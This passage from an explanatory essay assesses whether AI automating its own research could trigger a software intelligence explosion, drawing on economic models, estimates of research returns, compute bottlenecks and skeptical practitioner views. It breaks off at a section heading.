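The three cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year. After 12 months, efficiency has grown 3.6-fold at r = 0.8, 4-fold at r = 1 and 4.4-fold at r = 1.2, so measurements that could be off by 20% would not show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. The gains are about 10-fold, 16-fold and 31-fold after two years, and 40-fold, 256-fold and about 240,000-fold after four.

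Even at r = 0.8, efficiency keeps growing, eventually as the fourth power of time. Progress can also be fast at first when r is below 1, because r does not determine how long the first doubling takes. Forethought considers a case in which AI has just taken over all the research and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, with what the best AI systems now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

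A short first doubling could come from the switch to AI labour itself. If automation made the research workforce 100 times larger overnight, progress would speed up by a factor of 100^λ, which is 100 if λ = 1 and 10 if λ = 0.5. This jump happens once, whatever the value of β. After that, r determines whether progress speeds up further or slows down.

How sharply growth speeds up or slows down depends on the difference between λ and β, as well as on their ratio, r. With λ = 0.5, a 16-fold gain takes 27 months at r = 0.8 and 22 months at r = 1.2, compared with 32 and 20 months when λ = 1. Heavy duplication, which means a low λ, therefore brings both cases closer to steady growth and makes them harder to tell apart.

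Chan and colleagues apply the same formula to averages of published estimates, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times faster than at the start. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas λ usually represents researchers duplicating each other's work. Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to produce a timetable.

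### What the model assumes

All these calculations keep r constant. But Chan and colleagues expect AI progress to run into computational and physical limits eventually, which would stop r from staying above 1 for ever. At those limits r would be 0, since no amount of research would bring a further gain. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would really become infinite. He thinks the equation could still describe much of the rise well, just as exponential growth often describes the start of a process that later levels off.

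Forethought defends a constant r by pointing to experience curves. In many industries, each doubling of the total number of units ever produced has cut the cost per unit by about the same percentage, and for transistors and solar panels this held for decades. The comparison is imperfect because experience curves track production, not research. Forethought acknowledges this and says that its analysis could be overturned if the assumption is wrong. Another reason for caution is that economists have tested these models on growth of a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues doubt that the models hold for extremely large research workforces, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

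The equation L = C × A also assumes full automation. Suppose that people and AI systems can do the same tasks, that each group supplies half of the research labour, and that the number of people stays fixed. A 1% gain in efficiency then adds only 0.5% to the total labour, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. When AI supplies 80% of the labour, r has to be above 1.25, and the threshold falls to 1 only when AI does all the work. With r = 1.2, progress would slow while people still did a fifth of the work and speed up once AI did nearly all of it. Tasks that only people can do would hold progress back further, as would a shortage of computing power for experiments. Epoch AI warns that the model overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as on thinking.

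Holding computing power fixed has the opposite effect, because in practice companies keep adding chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which advances in one sector help research in others and higher output pays for more research. These extra feedback loops can help overcome diminishing returns, so growth could be explosive even if r for software alone were below 1. In one simple simulation, they automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

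The model's last assumption is that doubling the number of AI researchers is as good as making each one twice as productive. Tadepalli objects that, by the same reasoning, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Better training methods are especially hard to fit into the equation because they can give a company more capable AI systems instead of more copies of existing ones. Chan and colleagues treat such a gain as equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but call this potentially questionable.

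If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, improvements in quality could be worth more than the model allows, and the true r could be higher. Ord similarly argues that the model describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the extra copies are as useful as the equation implies. If the next advance needs an idea that no copy of the current system can find, doubling the number of copies will not help.

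## How fast AI research has been getting harder

Estimates of r come from past human research. The best-known evidence that research gets harder is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They treated a technology's growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each achieves. Thorstad's figure for chips, the 18-fold rise in the research needed for each doubling, comes from their work.

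Nobody keeps a register of everyone who works on a technology, so the number of researchers has to be estimated indirectly. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe how Bloom and colleagues did this for the whole US economy. They divided national investment in intellectual property by researchers' wages, which they approximated with the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Graduates in 1949 were not much like graduates in 2015, as Bloom and colleagues partly acknowledged. They also had to drop some promising cases, such as the enormous fall in the price of light, because they could not add up the effort across the many kinds of research that contributed, from electric generators to LEDs.

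### From growth rates to r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort. In the case of Moore's law, if transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled 21.5 times. Research effort grew 18-fold over the same period, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5.

Chips, the standard example of research getting harder, therefore have an r far above 1. Each doubling took more work than the last, so premise (1) of the hopeful argument is true of chips. But if chips had supplied their own researchers, the number of researchers would have grown faster than the difficulty, and premise (2) would have been false. Forethought gives similar values of r for the cost of computing, about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but says they may be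 somewhat too high.

The US economy gives the opposite result. Its total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014. Research effort grew by 5.15% a year, so r is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.32.

The figure for the whole economy is also less reliable than it looks. Productivity and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to tell how one affected the other. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are equivalent to about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research had no effect on productivity, so the claim that more researchers raised US productivity has to rest on other evidence.

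### The chess estimate

Dividing growth rates can also give a wrong estimate when the data are good. If a research team stays the same size but still makes some progress, the calculation divides a positive growth rate by zero, and r comes out infinite no matter how quickly the team is running out of ideas. The shortcut is most reliable when research effort and efficiency have both been growing at steady rates for a long time.

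Erdil and colleagues found a large error of this kind in the record of Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its strength and a daily count of the tests developers ran on proposed changes. They converted strength into efficiency using the Stockfish project's rule that about 99 Elo points are worth a doubling of computing power. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4.

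They then fitted Jones's full equation to the same data, allowing for random variation and for sudden jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, meaning that doubling the number of tests produced about 31% more progress, and a β of 0.48. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two methods give estimates of r for chess on opposite sides of 1. The second deserves more trust because it allows for progress that would have happened without any growth in testing. But its estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it does not show that r is below 1. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so that testing partly follows progress instead of causing it. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

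### Other software

Few kinds of software have records as detailed as Stockfish's. For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a deliberately broad assumption about r, centred on 1 with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and used the data to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
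|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. The SAT solver row also has the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time from another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for Moore's law.

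Epoch AI, the research organisation where all three worked, puts more weight on chess than on these fields because the chess data are better. The fields also define "efficiency" differently. The vision figure measures the computing power needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. But the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained system.

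### Forethought's range

In their 2025 analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from these results, giving most weight to computer vision. They added a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while computing degrees and programming jobs in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with especially great caution.

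Eth and Davidson then adjusted r upward for two reasons. First, developers also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it tools or better instructions, and these gains multiply the earlier ones. They think this could as much as double r. Second, new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, could plausibly double it again. Applying both adjustments in full would raise the vision estimate from 1.4 to 5.6, but they settled on a range of about 1 to 4.

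That range describes a period when computing power was growing quickly. For a software intelligence explosion, in which computing power stays fixed, they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers would have less room for experiments. All of these adjustments are informed guesses about what the measurements leave out, and they are as large as the differences between the fields.

A range of 0.5 to 2 for r covers almost every outcome that matters. Suppose again that λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Software would then become a thousand times more efficient in about 20 months if r stayed at 2, but the same gain would take more than 500 years if r stayed at 0.5.

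### Two counts of the same research

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, which matter most here because they are the systems now doing AI research. They first measured research effort by the number of papers on both language processing and deep learning. The whole 90% range for r was above 1, and the central estimate was higher than their estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

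They then tried a different measure, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. In the continuous growth rates that economists use, these are 1.3 and 0.85. To combine them, Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending, which they put at about two-thirds for computing power:

Growth of research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

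The estimate based on OpenAI's resources assumes that software efficiency triples every year, a continuous growth rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of 0.96. So the same model of research, applied to the same technology, gives an r above 1 when one counts papers but below 1 when one counts OpenAI's resources.

Neither count includes all the research that contributed to progress. Language models rely on "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them. A count of OpenAI's resources leaves out the academic research that OpenAI learned from. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than at AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

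A larger correction goes in the other direction. The figure of 0.96 applies when staff and computing power grow together. If automation multiplies only the researchers, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, only the one-third weight on labour counts. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would cut all their estimates to a third of their value, putting them all below 1. The correction depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, and the two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* produced different estimates of that.

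### How fast has software improved?

The other half of the calculation is just as uncertain. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed estimates of how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling. The main published estimates ranged from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, and their margins of error together spanned 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 50-fold.

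The table repeats the OpenAI calculation for different rates of progress. The last column applies Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing power.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r with computing power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (Ho and Whitfill's figure) | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold (Ho's later best guess) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Changing the figure from 3-fold to 10-fold raises r from just below 1 to 2. The 10-fold figure may not fit the whole period from 2022 to 2025, since Ho thinks progress may have sped up when companies began to rely more on training after the main run.

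The margins are wide partly because there are few models to compare. Researchers can plot how much training compute successive models needed to reach a given level of ability, but only a handful of models will be close to any one level. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. An estimate from these two models alone would be a fivefold gain every month, or about 244 million times a year.

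The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires stronger assumptions. Ho had used a model that assumed all companies had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that software quality differs between companies, and that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Companies also publish little about how much compute they use after the main training run, so none of the estimates fully covers recent progress. Some of the measured gain may also come from tuning models to do well on benchmarks, though Ho expects this part to be fairly small.

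Ho still thinks the evidence supports a several-fold gain each year. Results from different methods and individual cases are consistent with this. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, scored far higher than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after about the same amount of training compute. Comparisons like this suggest a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### Where the gains came from

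Even a correct estimate of the rate of improvement could give the wrong r if research effort did not cause the improvement. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. At 10-fold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time. The several differences between the two models' designs do not obviously explain so large a gain.

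Better data may explain part of the software progress. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gains came from replacing raw web text with filtered or machine-written text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Some of this text comes from larger models. DistilBERT, an early small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Most estimates of software progress leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so they overstate how fast software improved.

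The other explanation is that some improvements help more as models get bigger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study led by Hans Gundlach, compared the modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training run of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as efficient with a run 30 times larger. At that rate, every tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6, even without new ideas.

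Gundlach's team extrapolated these results to the much larger training runs of recent years and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The extrapolation was long, since the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of those runs. The study also ran no experiments on better data.

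If Gundlach's team is right, the usual estimates overstate r for a software intelligence explosion because they count gains from building larger models as the work of researchers. Those gains would stop if computing power stopped growing. Josephson adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and check.

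Better data could push the estimate either way, depending largely on whether AI can produce it or has to wait for people to supply it. Ho and Whitfill suggest that an explosion would look less likely if most progress came from data. But they also note that AI systems could filter data, write new problems and build the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. Ho later similarly suggested that a shortage of computing power might matter less for this kind of progress.

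After the review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than before, but did not rule it out. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would make software 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

### From human research to automated research

Even perfect records of past research would not cover the conditions of a software intelligence explosion, in which research labor would grow quickly while computing power stood still. AI companies have been adding staff and chips at the same time, so there has been no long period in which one grew quickly without the other. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

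Forethought describes how growing computing power could make past research look easier than future research. Each new generation of chips allowed larger models, so researchers could look for methods that worked at a size nobody had tried before. They may have been picking the easy ideas at each new size. If the hardware stayed fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same size, where the easy ideas might soon run out.

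The value of r could also change before AI takes over the research. Forethought points out that the sooner AI can do all the research, the less r will have fallen towards zero by then, and the more likely it is to be above 1. An estimate from the early 2020s is therefore more useful if AI takes over the research in 2027 than if it does so in 2045.

The data also don't show what happens when the workforce grows suddenly. In Jones's equation, enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, which Ho and Whitfill consider implausible because experiments take time. They describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but this model is harder to estimate from the available data. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argued in July 2026 that progress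 may depend on how well millions of automated researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. Past research offers little evidence on this, since no field has had so many researchers.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing records, and would now learn more from experiments. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, which never happened in the history of AI companies.

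They first propose measuring how much progress comes from data. A researcher could, for example, train an old design and a new one on both old and new data. If the old design did almost as well as the new one when trained on the new data, most of the gain would have come from the data. Gundlach's team ran controlled comparisons like this for algorithms, but only with small models.

A second experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve the software. If researchers with a tenth of the usual amount still made half the usual progress, computing power would matter, but much less than if progress had also fallen to a tenth. The assignment should be random because companies normally give the most computing power to the projects and people they expect to succeed, so an ordinary comparison would mix up the effect of computing power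 with the quality of the ideas.

The third proposal is to test whether improvements found with small models still work in large ones. If they usually do, automated researchers could learn a lot from cheap experiments, but if they often fail, each promising idea would need an expensive test. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

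The last experiment is the hardest to carry out because a full-scale test needs as much computing power as one of the largest training runs, which only a few companies could afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle the question, since researchers would still have to interpret the results with a model that might be wrong. Researchers would also learn more from the experiments about what drives progress now than about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. To measure β, they would have to work on the same problem long enough to use up a large share of the easy ideas.

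## Computing power and human-only tasks as limits

In the model behind r, progress depends only on research labour. AI companies also need chips to test ideas and, for now, people to do part of the work. Better software doesn't directly produce more of either, so the loop could slow even if good ideas stayed plentiful. How much it would slow depends on how well extra AI labour can substitute for chips and people.

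### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose rice becomes 10% cheaper relative to potatoes. If a household responds by eating about 20% more rice for every kilo of potatoes, its elasticity of substitution is 2. If it eats only 5% more, the elasticity is 0.5. For left and right shoes the elasticity is zero, since people buy them in pairs whatever their relative price.

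The usual formula for research that uses both computing power, K, and labour, L, is:

Research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and computing power stays the same, with equal weights on the two.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
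|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas got easier to find. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, and progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, there is no cap, but labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of one-third on labour, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate. The same correction cut their estimates to a third of their value.

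### What the companies' spending shows

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They compiled 27 yearly observations up to 2024, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so they could look at how far the companies shifted towards it. The method assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of chips and people for the research it wanted to do.

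The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour readily substitutes for computing power. Because larger models need larger experiments, Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that must be used in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes.

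An invented example shows how the same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth of its old level while wages stay the same, and a company goes from one unit of computing power per researcher to 400. That is a very strong response to the lower price, and σ is about 2.6. But suppose the company's largest model also takes 400 times as much computing power to train as before. Each researcher then has the same number of full-size experiments as at the start, and each experiment costs 40 times as much. The company still pays for the same number of experiments per researcher, so it apparently can't use more researchers instead, and σ is about zero.

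The second version has some statistical support. Adding the size of the largest models to the calculation moved the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, but it should have made little difference if raw computing power were the right input. However, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs.

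The first estimate is fragile too, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which means a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on research. Cunningham and colleagues call the study's findings inconclusive, which seems right. The study identifies the important question, whether researchers need experiments close to full size, but does not answer it.

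Even if they do, it may be possible to raise the ceiling. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size were as informative as a full-size one, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This would raise the ceiling only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments to raise it further.

More efficient software could also help if a company stopped trying to train more capable models for a while. Each gain in efficiency would then let the same chips run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because the full-size model improves along with the experiments, and a full-size experiment takes as much computing power as ever. If experiments and AI researchers grew at the same rate, neither would hold back the other, and the condition for acceleration would again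 be r above 1. They might not grow at the same rate, since experiments consist largely of training models, while AI researchers are finished models being run. The explosion would also be in efficiency at first, and new abilities would come only when the company used its better methods to train a larger model.

Computing power can limit training as well as experiments. Gundlach's team found that some improvements help more as models get bigger, and Cunningham and colleagues work through an extreme case. In their example, better methods multiply a model's ability only up to a level set by the computing power used to train it. With 10 units of computing power, improving the methods from 1 to 10 raises ability from 10 to 100, and further improvement adds nothing until computing power increases. They add that the real limit might be looser, because researchers may have found methods that suit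 large models as a result of companies building ever larger ones. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on that growth.

### Tasks that stay human

A shortage of people could hold back the loop in a similar way. In October 2026 the economist Karthik Tadepalli published a model in which AI research consists of many tasks, all necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is again the work done per unit of computing power, but here doing the same task better also counts as a gain. The numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed.

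The next table applies Tadepalli's formula to a hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry is the number of people who would be needed to do the same amount of research without AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, so extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Chips run 9,000 AI researchers | Chips run 90,000 | Chips run an unlimited number |
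|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,200 | 5,400 | 5,900 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 64,000 | 370,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 91,000 | 134 million |

The top row shows what happens if only efficiency improves. The laboratory gets ten times as many AI researchers, but its capacity grows by less than a third, because people can't keep up with the half of the work that only they can do. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers would raise capacity to only 5,900. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't get faster come to determine the overall pace.

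The first column of results shows what happens if only capability improves. When AI learns to do 90% of the tasks instead of 50%, the people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, and capacity more than doubles. After that, learning more tasks adds no capacity, because the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. The laboratory can never do more than 1,000 people and 9,000 AI researchers could do together. Without efficiency gains, the number of researchers stays fixed, so progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

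An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and in the long run the slower one determines the speed of progress. Tadepalli measures each as a rate of return on research. The return for efficiency is r, applied to the cost of running AI, not training it. The return for capability is the number of times the ceiling in the table's last column doubles when total research to date doubles. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns are above 1.

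AI never takes over every task in this model, so the model doesn't apply to a company that has automated all of its research. An explosion is still possible if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

### Whether both improve fast enough

Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency gains and focused mainly on the fall in the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year. The number of researchers at leading AI companies grew by about 2.4-fold a year, so the estimated returns for efficiency are just above 1.

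Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses AI's time horizon on METR's tasks, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of the tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At these rates, better software alone would shrink the human-only share of the work by about two-thirds a year.

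| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

For the last column, Tadepalli drew values for six uncertain inputs 200,000 times and counted how often each condition held. Both held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli does not call this the probability of an explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. He set them to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when people did most of the research.

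The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% figure does not reflect the limit that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. Another omission could make an explosion look less likely than it is. If AI became much better than the best people at choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as extra efficiency on one task.

The high figure for capability needs particular caution because it assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that METR's 96 tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research. Deciding which of two experiments to run might take an expert only ten minutes but still be too hard for an AI system that can write code for a day. If a few short tasks like this still needed humans, the human-only share would stop shrinking however long the time horizon became.

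On Tadepalli's numbers, though, efficiency is the more likely limit. Its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and their central estimate is so close to 1 that reducing it by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. The uncertainty is much larger than 6%. One of the four estimates, which counts only improvements that help models of every size equally, implies efficiency growth of just 9% a year and returns of about 0.1. The estimate from the cost of running models implies growth of 3.2-fold a year and returns of about 1.4. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

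### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more sceptical, based on his experience of how laboratories train models. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is automating much of the engineering and expects it to take over basic research and optimisation too. But he thinks friction weakens the self-improvement loop with each cycle, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He gives three sources of friction.

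Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's test loss, but a better number doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers get many improvements to work together. In the training that follows the main run, he says, over 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also says that "AutoML", the automated search for better model designs, caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how he worked.

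Cunningham and colleagues have a simple model of what happens if AI can improve only part of the software. Suppose a training run costs 100 units, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 55. Even if AI makes that process free, the total is still 50. The result is a "growth spurt" in which progress speeds up and then stalls, unless AI starts to improve the other half too.

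Lambert's second source of friction is the difficulty of using many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to produce similar ideas, so adding more leads to more repetition. He thinks progress would eventually depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments.

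Human supervision would stop being a limit if AI systems became good enough to plan the work themselves, although Lambert expects them to run into the same problem. A more lasting difficulty is that their ideas are similar, which means a low λ in Jones's equation. Estimates of r from past research already allow for people duplicating each other's work, but thousands of copies of one model might duplicate far more than thousands of people with different training and interests. In that case, the estimates would be too high for automated research.

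The third source of friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert does not think this slows progress much, but he expects it to last however good the models become. He thinks a company is unlikely to set aside billions of dollars' worth of computing power for AI systems to run entire experiments on their own.

Lambert bases these points on his judgement as a practitioner and doesn't measure how much each source of friction slows the loop. He also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In support, he quotes a finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Like Thorstad's figures for drug research, this evidence supports premise (1) of the hopeful argument better than premise (2).

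In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) wrote that by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were running thousands of agents at once, and fairly productively. A company with a thousand researchers would reach that number with a few agents each, so this larger scale does not refute his earlier argument. Three days later, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) said that he and his guest, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, were very uncertain about where AI was heading.

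### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Most of these limits are tightest when the number of chips stays fixed. But the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an estimate cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. They argue that AI could sustain this growth through two further feedback loops. It could help design better chips, so that the same money buys more computing power. It could also raise the output of the whole economy, and some of the extra output would pay for more chips.

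In an economy without AI workers, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many people to use them. When AI can do some of their tasks, investment also adds to the workforce. These AI workers also do research, which makes everyone more productive. Growth becomes explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Davidson and colleagues calculate that this would happen if AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector, including research. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. This is because diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in chip research than in other research, as the high estimates of r for computing hardware also suggest.

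The 13% figure depends on the generous assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which means that human-only tasks slow growth but never cap it. Davidson and colleagues also use this assumption in their simulation where growth becomes infinite within six years, although they think bottlenecks are important in reality. With an elasticity below 1, each further AI worker would add less than the last, and the boost from any fixed amount of automation would fade.

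According to Davidson and colleagues, growth can still be explosive despite bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. This requirement resembles Tadepalli's condition for capability and is much harder to meet than reaching 13% once. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach the model's infinite growth.

Forethought roughly estimates the odds that each loop alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI can do the research. It gives about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips, and considers acceleration more likely still if all three operate together. These odds are judgements that draw on then-unpublished mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. They are not independent support for the 13% figure, because Halperin and Houlden are two of the four economists behind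 it.

The loops that Forethought thinks most likely to work are also slower. A company can put better software on its existing chips immediately, but adding chips requires factories, data centres, electricity and money. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy might not grow fast enough to pay for ever more AI research. A single company can benefit sooner by spending the revenue from a better model on chips. But AI companies currently get most of their money from outside investors, so this loop depends heavily on what investors expect.

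A shortage of chips could therefore slow the software loop without stopping AI progress for good. If software improved quickly for a year and computing power for experiments then ran short, premise (2) would hold for a time. Progress would pick up again as new chips arrived, and the methods and AI researchers developed during the fast year would be ready to use them.

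## How growth could flatten, and at what level

A shortage of chips or people slows the self-improvement loop only while the shortage lasts. In the long run, progress could flatten in two other ways. The growth rate could stop rising, so that ability keeps growing at a steady percentage rate, or ability itself could reach a plateau. Steady growth might still be far too fast for people to keep up with, and a plateau helps them only if it is low enough.

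### Growth in steps

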